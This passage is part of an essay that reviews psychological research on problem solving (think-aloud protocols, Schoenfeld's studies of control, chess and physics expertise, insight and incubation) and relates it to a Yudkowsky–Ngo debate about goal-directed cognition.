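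Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, recalls realising that each named strategy was a family of strategies. For example, there are at least a dozen ways to make an easier related problem. He found that students could master a family by learning its main members one at a time. But having more strategies makes control more important, because a solver who has learned a dozen versions of each of ten Pólya strategies has 120 things to try, most of them useless for the problem at hand.

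### Thinking aloud

A finished proof leaves out the attempts that failed, so it doesn't show how its author chose among the options. Researchers therefore ask people to say what they are thinking as they work, and use the transcript, called a think-aloud protocol, as data. Many psychologists had long distrusted such reports as a form of introspection. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) set out to show when they can be trusted.

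They start from the idea that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at once. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report the number 315, because she has to remember that 7 × 45 is 315 while she works out the rest. If asked how she knows that 3 + 4 is 7, she has no steps to report, because the answer comes to her directly from long-term memory.

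Whether speaking changes the thinking depends on what she has to put into words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels:

1. She says aloud thoughts that are already in words. This should change nothing.
2. She finds words for something she is attending to in another form, such as an image. This may slow her down, but she should solve the problem in the same way.
3. She selects, explains or justifies her thoughts. She now has to think about things she might otherwise have ignored, which can change how she solves the problem.

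The experiments they review mostly fit this account. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, and 20 others worked silently. The talkers took about 50% longer but solved as many problems. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while trying to prove theorems in logic with 64 who had worked on the same theorems silently. Both groups explored essentially the same parts of the search tree, including the dead ends, and found proofs about equally often.

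Explaining each move had a much larger effect. In 1962 Gagné and Smith tested people on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. Those who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions, and later did better on a harder version. Having to give reasons seems to have made them plan.

Thinking aloud may reduce planning ahead, which is what researchers on control want to observe. In Ericsson's own experiments with a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud used more moves on the first few puzzles than people who worked in silence, apparently because the silent group planned further ahead. But the groups also entered their moves in different ways, so talking may not have been the cause.

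Other critics thought that speech also changes thought. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) responded to Smagorinsky, who argued that putting thinking into speech takes it to "a new level of articulation". They again contrasted thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thinking. The 1962 results suggest that Smagorinsky was right about explaining, but Newell and Simon's comparison shows little sign of the same effect when people just say what is on their minds.

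Protocols also have gaps. As people practise a task, its steps become automatic and they stop reporting them, so an expert may have less to say than a beginner. People also tend to go quiet when the work is hardest. The psychologist Karl Duncker warned that a protocol is fairly reliable about what it contains but not about what it leaves out. A protocol is therefore better evidence that a solver had a goal than that she had none.

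Even then, the strength of the evidence depends on how the solver was questioned. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a solver used a certain lemma as a subgoal. If he asks her directly and she says yes, she may only be agreeing with him. The evidence is better if he asks whether she had any subgoals and she names the lemma, and better still if she says, without being asked, that she was trying to prove it.

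### Nisbett and Wilson's doubts

Three years before Ericsson and Simon's article, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They suggested that people explaining a judgement or a solution often give a plausible theory of what would cause such a response, rather than consulting a memory of how they reached it. The theory is sometimes right, but an outside observer could have guessed it too.

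One of their main examples is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. A psychology professor explained his solution by saying he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

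Ericsson and Simon replied that many of the studies in the review had asked the wrong questions or asked them too late. Some experimenters had waited so long that people had probably forgotten what they were thinking. Others had asked why someone took more electric shocks than average, which prompts people to theorize, or how people would have behaved in different circumstances, which nobody can answer from memory. In Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who described a single step may have attended to the hint too briefly to remember it.

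That reply explains the forgotten hint better than the useless one. People who credited the useless hint were filling a gap in memory with a guess, and nothing in their answers showed this. But the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Ericsson and Simon also warned that people fill gaps in this way, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what their plans are and often what intermediate results they have reached.

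*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection. Many writers have taken Nisbett and Wilson's experiment on how shoppers choose stockings to show that people can't observe their own decisions. According to the article, these writers confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. Someone in Maier's room could know that she was thinking about weights and pendulums without knowing what had made her think of pendulums.

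For research on control, this means that it matters when a remark is made. A student who says during a session that she is getting nowhere is reporting her current assessment, but if she explains a week later why she gave up, she may be offering the kind of theory that Nisbett and Wilson described.

### Twenty minutes on one idea

In his 1985 book, *Mathematical Problem Solving*, Schoenfeld described how he recorded people working on unfamiliar problems, alone or in pairs, without interrupting them. He divided each session into periods of reading, analysis, exploration, planning, implementation and verification, and plotted them on a timeline of about twenty minutes.

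In one session, a pair of students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it until time ran out, despite clear evidence that they were making no progress. When Schoenfeld then asked how the approach would have helped them solve the problem, they couldn't say. In his collection of more than a hundred videotapes of school and college students, roughly 60% of the attempts followed this pattern of making a quick decision and never reconsidering it.

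These students worked hard on a subgoal for the whole session, but had lost track of what it was for, if they ever knew. Having a goal within the problem was evidently not enough to keep their search under control.

A member of a university mathematics department worked very differently on a difficult two-part problem. He spent more than half his time trying to make sense of it, and didn't carry out an approach until he was sure it was the right one. Several times he commented aloud on how he was doing. Once he said he didn't know where to start, and then analysed the problem for two minutes. Later he noticed that he needed only one particular technique to finish, and used it. He had plenty of ideas that would have led nowhere, but he dropped them and solved a problem that the vast majority of students did not.

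Schoenfeld reports that when the expert started, he could readily recall fewer of the relevant facts and procedures than most of the students could. That makes his control a more plausible reason for his success, although he also had years of experience in judging which ideas look promising. Schoenfeld regards the two sessions as fairly typical of students and experts.

He also tried to teach control. For about a third of his college course, students worked in small groups while he walked around the room. At any moment he might ask them what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help them. At first they didn't know how to answer. Then they began to discuss the answers before he reached them, and by the end of the term this was a habit. His questions resembled Gagné and Smith's instruction to give a reason for each move.

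After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern. One pair began with an assumption they couldn't justify, noticed this within a few minutes and dropped it. They then spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations before one of them said, "Let's start all over and forget about this." They soon found a solution. Schoenfeld admits that solving such problems depends a good deal on luck and prior knowledge, but abandoning the calculations gave the students time to try another approach.

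The large fall from 60% to under 20% is good evidence that students can learn to reconsider. It is weaker evidence that better control led them to solve more problems, because the same course taught them detailed versions of Pólya's strategies and tried to change their beliefs about mathematics, and either could have helped. Schoenfeld also points out a limit of the coding, which researchers have since applied to AI reasoning models. It can show whether solvers make decisions about their own work and what follows from those decisions, but it reveals little or nothing about how successful monitoring works.

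Poor control can also make people stop too early. Schoenfeld describes students who had only ever done short exercises and had come to believe that anyone can solve any problem in five minutes or less. They gave up on problems they might have solved if they had persisted. Control therefore requires judging whether more time on an approach is likely to help, not just being ready to give up.

### Twelve mathematicians

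Schoenfeld's best-known example of expert control is one man, whereas Carlson and Bloom (2005), in *The cyclic nature of problem solving*, observed 12 mathematicians as each worked on four tasks. They describe four phases: getting to know the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. If the check fails, the solver returns to planning. This is close to Pólya's scheme, but Carlson and Bloom put more emphasis on repeating the cycle.

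Planning contains a smaller cycle. The mathematician conjectures that an approach might work, imagines how it would go, and evaluates what she imagined. If she doesn't like the result, she conjectures something else, and she may repeat the cycle several times before committing to a long calculation. Schoenfeld's students often skipped this stage and learned whether an approach worked only by doing the calculation, if they learned this at all.

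The smaller cycle is clearer evidence of consequentialist cognition than the remarks about logic rules that Simon and Newell recorded. A person who rejects an approach because of where they imagine it would lead is choosing by predicted results, whereas the remarks may show only recognition.

Carlson and Bloom also include emotion in their account of control. Even experienced mathematicians get frustrated, and how they manage it affects their decisions. Frustration may be the first sign that an approach isn't working, but it can also lead a solver to abandon an approach that only needs more time. Confidence helps a solver persist with a hard problem, but it can also keep them working on a bad idea. A good solver has to judge how far to trust these feelings as signs of how the work is going.

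All 12 participants were mathematicians, so the study can't show which of these habits distinguish them from weaker solvers. The study also isn't an independent test of the earlier theories, because Carlson and Bloom started with a framework drawn from previous research and changed it to fit what they saw.

### What control requires

Control fits Yudkowsky's definition of consequentialist cognition. In the formula Σ *P(r | x) s(r)*, the step *x* can be "spend five more minutes on this calculation" or "start again", and *r* is where that decision leaves the solver. Schoenfeld later came to a similar view. In his theory, people mostly follow routines in familiar situations, but when something unexpected happens, they can be modelled as weighing their options by subjective expected utility, that is, by how much they value each possible result and how likely they think it is.

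Suppose a student gives her approach an even chance of being right. If it is right, she expects a result within ten minutes, and it is equally likely to come at any moment in that time. After five minutes without a result, the chance that the approach is right has fallen to one in three. After eight minutes it is one in six, and another idea may well look better. To decide whether to switch, she needs to know how long she has been working and what else she could try, and to have rough estimates of the chances, but she doesn't need to want anything beyond the problem.

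Simple programs already had control of this kind. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver dropped a subgoal if it looked no easier than an earlier one. Schoenfeld mentions NOAH, a planning program from 1974, whose designer was concerned with the order of a plan's steps. For example, someone who has to paint a ladder and a ceiling should paint the ceiling first, while the ladder is still dry enough to climb. Neither program had lasting aims, though both worked in far simpler settings than a mathematician does.

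Someone else can also help control a solver's search. Schoenfeld asked his students about what they were doing before they began asking themselves. Lester, Garofalo and Kroll, who taught seventh graders for 12 weeks, had the teacher act as an external monitor during problem solving. If a teacher can do the monitoring while a student does the mathematics, the two don't have to come from a single set of aims. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that an outer framework could direct a shallow theorem-prover without being reflective.

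But good control does draw on self-knowledge. When the mathematician said he needed only one more technique, he was relying on knowing that he could carry it out. A solver who often makes algebra mistakes should check for them more often than one who doesn't. People build up this knowledge over years, so they use more than a record of the current attempt. It is still knowledge about abilities, and someone can know that her algebra is poor without having any plans for her life.

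A better argument for Yudkowsky is that control looks much the same in different activities. Schoenfeld observes that a reader who goes back over a confusing paragraph, a writer who scraps a digression and a solver who starts again are all checking their progress and acting on what they find. He also sees a parallel in a 1979 study by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, who asked people to plan a day's errands in an imaginary town. The planners changed course as they noticed new opportunities or constraints, much as people do on a hard problem, and rarely worked neatly from a general plan down to the details. If the same ability controls all these activities, a person who gets better at controlling their search for a proof might also get better at managing their life.

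Schoenfeld wrote in 1992 that researchers had no good theory of what control is and couldn't say whether it is the same across subjects. He noted that young children can be remarkably subtle in steering a conversation with their parents, but he had almost no idea whether this has a common basis with control in mathematics. Lester and colleagues concluded that teaching children to monitor their thinking works best within a particular subject. Most of the students who spent twenty minutes on a dead end could presumably have run a day's errands without getting stuck in a similar way. They may have lacked a separate skill, or they may have had the general one without knowing what failure looks like in mathematics. It is harder to tell that a page of algebra is leading nowhere than to see that a shop is closed.

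Solvers in Schoenfeld's laboratory also had little reason to consider wider aims. He chose the problems, fixed the goal and kept the sessions short, as he later acknowledged. The students never had to decide whether a problem was worth twenty minutes. A mathematician who has worked on a conjecture for two years has to decide whether it is worth a third. She can't decide that from any record of the attempt, because she has to compare the conjecture with other problems she could work on and with whatever else she wants to do with the year.

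## Do experts search less and recognise more?

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he thought mathematics relied on pattern recognition much more than running a company does. If so, students may search for subgoals only because they can't yet see what to do, and experts may need to search far less. Ngo also proposed that people pursue goals because of evolved emotions and reward signals. He thought people without these would be much safer and not that much worse at recognising patterns.

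Psychologists have studied the balance between recognition and search mostly in chess, where players have numerical ratings and researchers can count the moves a player considers.

### What a chess master sees

In a 1946 study, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. But the masters soon turned to good moves, while weaker players spent a long time working out the consequences of bad ones.

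De Groot did find a large difference in memory. He showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to set it up again. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. The master's advantage disappeared, so the master evidently didn't have a better memory in general.

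Chase and Simon propose that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks. Short-term memory holds only about five chunks, so someone who remembers 20 pieces must store them in groups of four or five. Remembering whole games seems to matter much less. In another test, the master recognised four of nine positions within a second, but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

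The study tested only one player at each level, though its results agree closely with de Groot's. Gobet and Simon (*Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, 1998) defend an estimate that a chess expert needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. They also report that strong players have a small advantage even on random boards, as the theory predicts.

### How far ahead strong players look

Remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move, and de Groot may have had too few players to detect modest differences in search. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. The table gives depth in plies (moves by one side).

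| Level (rating) | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master (2200–2450) | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| Expert (2000–2200) | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 |

The masters examined about as many positions as the class A players did, but they considered half as many first moves and followed them further. The difference in depth between masters and class B players is probably not due to chance, though the differences in the number of positions examined could easily be.

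The gap in search between stronger and weaker players is much wider on harder positions. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) found that stronger players searched complex positions faster, deeper and more widely. Strong masters sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies. When the same players had only ten seconds to decide, they behaved as theories of pattern recognition predict. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that players use whichever method suits the task. De Groot's grandmasters may have had little reason to search the position he gave them.

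The relation between skill and amount of search isn't linear, however. Gobet mentions a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma in which masters examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's study about 70 years later with 22 players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

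Strong players are also better at judging when search is worth the time. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues analysed over 12 million online games. They estimated the benefit of thinking about a position by measuring how much deep search improved a chess program's choice of move. Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, and this tendency was stronger in better players.

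Gobet and Simon argue that in chess, recognition makes search possible rather than replacing it. When a master imagines a move, she recognises patterns in the resulting position just as she would on the board, and these patterns suggest what to consider next.

Some evidence suggests that search and recognition improve together. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had 30 people play a form of four-in-a-row over five sessions. They fitted a computer model of search to each person's moves and estimated that people planned further ahead in later sessions and overlooked fewer features of the board. They attributed 36 points of the average 90-point rating gain to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. In a separate memory test, experts were better at reconstructing the features that the model used to evaluate positions.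 The researchers suggest that sharper recognition lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. The estimates of planning depth depend on the model, but the same trend appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

### Forwards and backwards in physics

Research on physics problem solving gives Ngo's suggestion more support. In *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems*, Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980) compared how experts and novices solved textbook problems. Novices worked backwards from the unknown quantity to the given ones, while experts worked forwards from the given quantities.

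In a summary of the article, Hambrick (1998) illustrates this with a block sliding down a slope. The block starts from rest, and the slope is 8 metres long and drops 3 metres for every 5 metres along it. The coefficient of friction is 0.25, and gravity pulls with 10 newtons per kilogram. The problem is to find the block's speed at the bottom.

| Step | Novice, working backwards | Expert, working forwards |
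|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants the speed *v*. Remembers *v*² = 2*al*, where *l* is the length of the slope, but doesn't know the acceleration *a* | Works out that gravity pulls the block along the slope with 6 newtons per kilogram and friction holds it back with 2 |
| 2 | Wants *a*, so needs the total force along the slope | Gets an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared |
| 3 | Works out the pull of 6 and the friction of 2, and gets *a* = 4 | Gets *v*² = 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, so *v* is 8 metres per second |
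| 4 | Returns to the first equation and gets *v* = 8 | |

The novice uses means-ends analysis, turning each missing quantity into a subgoal. The expert gets the same answer without stating any subgoals. When experts solve such problems aloud, they tend to mention the quantity they are putting into an equation but not the equation they got it from. *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (1980), by the same four researchers, describes two computer models of physics solvers. The models differed in how they selected principles, and the more competent one applied them more automatically. Together they predicted quite well the order in which people used the principles.

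Experts here seem to choose steps for their predicted results less than novices do, whereas one would expect the reverse if skill consisted of choosing steps that way. But the expert also had the information to work out how long the slide takes, or how much heat the friction produces, and she didn't. Either she still had the question in mind, or she recognised a familiar type of problem and remembered which quantities people usually need for it.

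Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied how people recognise types of problem. They asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems about the same objects, such as blocks on slopes. The doctoral students grouped them by the physical law they needed, such as conservation of energy. The doctoral students took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30, so they weren't just recognising the type at a glance.

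In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote problems that involved the same objects but required different laws. One novice put two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the 20 problems by the laws the researchers intended. *Expertise in Problem Solving* says that novices also often don't know when to use the physics they have learned.

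Two of Chi and colleagues' problems were identical except for the question at the end. Sorting them correctly requires reading the question, so in this case the goal is part of what the expert recognises. But a solver can also recognise a type of problem before she knows the goal. In a 1978 study that Chi and colleagues cite, Hinsley, Hayes and Simon found that college students could sometimes identify a type of algebra problem from its first phrase. After hearing "a river steamer", a student might guess that the problem was about travelling with and against a current. That wouldn't tell her whether to calculate the speed of the boat or of the river.

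### When a specific goal gets in the way

Searching for answers may be a poor way for novices to learn these types. Sweller (1988), in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, argued that means-ends analysis takes up mental capacity that people need for learning. The novice with the sliding block has to keep in mind the speed she wants, the acceleration she is missing and the equation she will return to. She may get the right answer without noticing that the slope's angle and the friction determine the acceleration, whatever the slope's length. She would need to know that kind of pattern to work forwards next time.

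One remedy is to make the problem goal-free, asking her to find out whatever she can about the block instead of a specific quantity. With no target to compare her position with, she works forwards from what she knows, as experts do, and has more attention left for noticing which steps each situation allows. *Cognitive Load Theory (John Sweller)*, a guide for teachers, recommends either goal-free problems or worked examples, in which students study a finished solution.

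The method suits problems with only a few quantities to find. Someone who tried to prove a theorem by deriving whatever she could from the axioms might never get near it. Sweller's point is about learning, and a specific goal that hinders a student can still be indispensable to someone who needs the answer.

His argument also counts against the idea that expertise comes mainly from searching for answers. If it did, students who concentrate on reaching the target should learn the most. But a goal-free student still has the goal of finding things out, and her teacher has usually chosen a problem in which the things she can find are useful.

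### Unfamiliar problems

A solver can work forwards when she knows what kind of problem she has. Schoenfeld's mathematician didn't know this, so he had to search and monitor his progress, as Carlson and Bloom's mathematicians did. Mathematicians therefore still search when recognising the problem doesn't give them a method.

These observations don't show how much less the same people would have searched on familiar problems. A better test would be to give each mathematician problems from their own field and from another, and count the approaches they consider. Recognition probably helps with both kinds of problem, as it did when Schoenfeld's mathematician spotted the last technique he needed.

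A 1982 chess experiment by Holding and Reynolds comes closer to separating stored patterns from search. They showed players random positions, which contain few familiar patterns. Stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker ones did, but were better at finding a good move. This suggests that skill includes more than recognising what is on the board. Gobet and Simon object that a memory test on the first position doesn't measure what players recognise in the positions they imagine a few moves later, which may well contain familiar patterns. The objection is fair, but the players would still have had to search to reach those patterns.

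Ngo's suggestion therefore describes routine work better than research. A problem that an expert can solve entirely by recognising its type is an exercise for her, even if it would be hard for a student. A mathematician trying to prove something new may recognise most of the steps she considers, but she still has to find an order in which they lead to the theorem.

### The cat's reflexes

Yudkowsky's argument also covers cases where an expert doesn't search at all. Ngo had given the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that recognises patterns rather than searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that no animal is only a visual cortex. He gave the example of a cat that changes its habits after missing a mouse, so that its later catches depend on those earlier results even when it isn't searching. He said the same applies to people, who also search through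 imagined plans.

On this reading, an expert's recognition draws on the results of earlier search. Suppose a mathematician sees a problem about whole numbers and at once thinks of checking whether they are odd or even. She hasn't compared this with other options, but she may think of it because it has solved problems for her before. Chase and Simon described chess in a similar way, writing that masters now use "fast, unconscious perceptual processing" to reach what they once worked out through slow, deliberate reasoning.

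Ngo could answer that people also pick up patterns without trying to achieve anything with them. A child learns which sentences sound right mostly by listening, and a mathematician who reads thousands of proofs might come to expect certain lemmas in the same way. The mathematician could then recognise many of the steps that a novice has to search for, without having learned to recognise them by searching.

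Chase and Simon tested players who were already skilled, so their results fit both readings. Van Opheusden and colleagues followed people as they improved, but say their model doesn't explain how particular experiences produced the improvement.

Studying how people learn is one way to separate the readings. Yudkowsky said that if failing to catch a mouse doesn't change the cat's visual cortex, the visual cortex isn't part of that goal-directed loop. In a comparable mathematics experiment, one group of students could study proofs by guessing each next line, while another used the same theorems to solve problems and found out whether they had succeeded. If both groups became equally good at spotting useful lemmas in new problems, students wouldn't need to pursue results themselves to acquire the skill. Sweller's case for worked examples somewhat supports this. But people write down proofs that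 succeeded and throw away most of those that failed, so a student who only reads is still learning from the results of other people's searches.

A second test is to change the goal. Someone could ask a chess master to play a game in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. If her recognition stores the results of playing to win, the first moves that come to mind should be bad, and she should have to search for better ones. If she has only learned which arrangements of pieces are common, she should still see the groups on the board, without feeling drawn to the usual moves. Gobet and Simon report a milder case from Saariluoma's research, in which players often chose a familiar way of forcing checkmate even when a shorter but less common one was available. That looks like a stored solution, although either checkmate would have won the game.

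The stored-search interpretation seems more likely for chess, where players find out after every game whether they won. Mathematicians get clear results less often and learn much more by reading. Even if the interpretation is right for both, the successes that shaped a mathematician's recognition were mostly successes at mathematics, just as the cat's successes were at catching mice. Her quick sense that a lemma will help would then be evidence that she had pursued goals within earlier problems, but not that she had pursued anything beyond them.

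## Is insight part of goal-directed search?

Experts can recognise a useful step while working on a problem, but mathematicians also describe solutions that came to them while they were travelling, walking or waking up. Such an insight is a sudden change in understanding that makes it possible to solve the problem. People don't choose insights from a list of options, so insight seems to fit poorly with Yudkowsky's account of hard thinking as a search for steps with good results.

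### Poincaré's omnibus

In 1908 the French mathematician Poincaré, in *L'Invention Mathématique*, recalled how he had discovered Fuchsian functions nearly thirty years earlier. These functions repeat their values under certain transformations, much as a regular wave repeats along its length. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist. He sat at his table for an hour or two each day and tried many combinations without result. Then one evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and he felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had proved that some of these functions exist.

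Next, he deliberately set out to write the functions as one series divided by another, using an analogy with a better-known family of functions as a guide. He then left Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define his functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. Feeling perfectly certain, he went on with a conversation he had already begun, and he checked the result when he got home. Two more ideas came to him in the same way, one on a clifftop walk after he had given up in disgust on some questions in arithmetic, and the other in the street during his military service.

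Poincaré concluded that his mind had gone on working without his knowledge. He compared ideas to atoms hooked to a wall. Deliberate work unhooks some of them, and they continue to move and collide after he stops. Most of the resulting combinations are useless, and he becomes aware only of the few that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty. He did not think the atoms were selected at random, because his will had "pursued a perfectly determined aim" in unhooking them. Unconscious work gave him starting points for long calculations but never their answers, and he thought it was fruitful only if conscious work came before and after it.

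Hadamard (1945), in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, largely agreed and added an experience of his own. A noise woke him abruptly, and a solution he had long been looking for appeared at once, in a direction he had never tried. He also discussed a survey by the journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique*, which had sent mathematicians about thirty questions on their working habits and how they made their main discoveries. He was not impressed with the answers, because few respondents had done notable work and the journal had asked about successes but not failures. He preferred to put some of the questions to Jules Drach, a mathematician he admired.

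The English social psychologist Graham Wallas had already turned such stories into a general four-stage scheme in his 1926 book *The Art of Thought*. The thinker works on the problem (preparation), leaves it alone (incubation), has the idea (illumination), and checks it (verification). According to The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013), Wallas based the scheme on his own observations and the accounts of famous inventors, so its agreement with Poincaré's story is not independent confirmation.

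Recollections like these are weak evidence. Poincaré could have thought briefly about his functions during the excursion and forgotten doing so decades later. People also tend not to report the times when no idea came to them, and they have little reason to remember a sudden idea that turned out to be wrong. Poincaré admitted to having such mistaken ideas, particularly when half asleep, and said they had felt just as certain as the good ones.

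### How close does the answer feel?

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) questioned people while they worked on problems, rather than relying on old memories. Every 15 seconds, each person marked a point on a scale from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the solution. Someone using means-ends analysis should feel warmer as they get closer to the goal.

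In a version of one of their insight problems, the solver must put 17 animals in four pens so that each pen holds an odd number. This is impossible with separate pens, because four odd numbers always add up to an even number. The solution is to nest the pens and put all 17 animals in the innermost one, so that every pen holds 17.

In the main experiment, 39 students gave usable ratings on both insight problems and school algebra. During the last minute before a correct answer, their warmth ratings rose gradually on the algebra and hardly at all on the insight problems. The students were fairly good at predicting which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems. On a scale where 0 means no relation between prediction and result and 1 means a perfect one, their predictions averaged 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight.

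The choice of problems limits how much this proves. Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no well-defined criterion for an insight problem. They dropped puzzles that people in earlier experiments had described as a grind, and looked for ones that, unlike most proofs, needed little work beyond a single idea. The difference in warmth ratings also doesn't always appear. When people tried to work out how magic tricks were done, their ratings didn't separate the solutions they called insights from the rest.

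A solver can also have a goal while her ratings stay flat. The person with the two pails got no closer to six quarts for several moves, although every move was part of her plan. Someone puzzling over the pens wants the answer throughout, but has no useful measure of how close she is to it. Metcalfe and Wiebe's results do count against the idea that people always find solutions by steadily reducing a difference they can see.

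The feeling of certainty is a surprisingly good guide. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* (Vitello and Salvi, 2023) reviews experiments with anagrams, picture puzzles and other tasks in which sudden solutions were more often correct than those people worked out step by step. Some of this advantage may arise because people who work step by step can guess from partial results when time is short, and some of those guesses are wrong. Those waiting for an insight have nothing to base a guess on, so they run out of time instead of giving a wrong answer. False insights also occur, and they seem to feel the same as correct ones. People's pupils tend to widen about a fifth of a second before they report an insight, whether or not it is correct.

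### What a break does

Poincaré's unconscious work is one explanation of incubation, in which a problem becomes easier after a period away from it. Hadamard considered two simpler explanations, that the solver may just be rested or that she may have forgotten a false start that was blocking her. He accepted that either could explain a discovery made when someone returns to a problem after months away. But in both cases the solver still has to make a new effort, and Poincaré was chatting to a companion when he had his idea. This objection depends on Poincaré's memory being accurate.

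Experiments show that breaks help somewhat. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which means a typical person who takes a break does better than about 61% of those who don't. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, combined 52 studies and found an average effect of 0.39, with a margin of error (0.25 to 0.53) that includes the earlier estimate.

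Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, which fits Poincaré's claim that deliberate work has to come first. On word puzzles, people gained more from doing an easy task during the break than from resting, which counts against the idea that they only needed rest. A demanding task during the break reduced the benefit. This may be because unconscious work needs some of the mental capacity that the task uses up, but Liu and colleagues found no clear effect of the task's mental load.

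None of the three explanations accounts for everything, and more than one may be right. These experiments involve short tasks and mostly short breaks, so they are weak evidence about what happened to Poincaré between Caen and the omnibus.

### Sudden understanding in a geometry lesson

Ordinary people have mathematical insights too. In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 adults what it means for a line on a curved surface to be straight. Mathematicians call such a line a geodesic. The equator is a geodesic on a globe. Most people think the other circles of latitude look straight, but they are not geodesics. The lessons used simple models. For example, a toy car can roll along the equator without steering, and a strip of tape lies flat along the equator but wrinkles along a smaller circle.

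When asked at the end, 34 of the 56 participants said they had had a "Eureka" moment during the experiment. Those 34 were better at identifying surprising straight lines on surfaces that the lessons hadn't mentioned. One example is a line that winds round a cylinder like the stripe on a barber's pole. It counts as straight because unrolling the cylinder turns it into an ordinary straight line.

People who had done well on the tests may have been more likely to remember a moment of insight. Barot and colleagues partly address this by also asking people how confident they were in their understanding. Eureka reports and confidence were associated with somewhat different patterns of performance, which suggests that a Eureka report is not just another way of saying "I think I did well". The researchers conclude that part of the learning behind these moments is hidden from the learner until it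 is complete. That seems reasonable, though an experiment that asked people to report each insight as it happened would be more convincing.

### Six mathematicians at their blackboards

Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, looked for signs that an insight was coming. They filmed mathematicians with doctoral-level training working alone at blackboards in their own departments. The problems came from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, in which contestants have six hours for twelve problems and the median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120.

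One researcher, who didn't know the hypothesis, noted each time a mathematician's attention moved from one thing on the board to another, judging by where the mathematician looked, pointed, wrote or erased. There were 4,653 such shifts across 14 sessions. A second person marked every moment when a mathematician said something like "Oh, I see!" There were 27 of these insights, spread over 13 of the 14 sessions.

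The researchers then measured how unexpected each shift was, given what the mathematician had been doing for the past minute. The measure is called surprisal:

*h* = −log₂ *P*(event | recent context)

Suppose a mathematician has looked away from a diagram eight times in the last minute: four times to an equation, twice to a table, once to a sketch and once to a list. Based on that record, the probability that she will look at the equation next is 1/2, and the surprisal if she does is 1. The table has a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of 2, and the sketch has a probability of 1/8 and a surprisal of 3. Surprisal rises by 1 each time the probability halves, and an event certain to happen has a surprisal of 0.

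One of the mathematicians had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers. She usually turned from it to a nearby list of numbers, a move with a typical probability of 0.44 and a surprisal of 1.2. Halfway through the session, she turned instead to a triangle on the far side of the board, a move with a probability of 0.11 and a surprisal of about 3.2. She had an insight about thirty seconds later.

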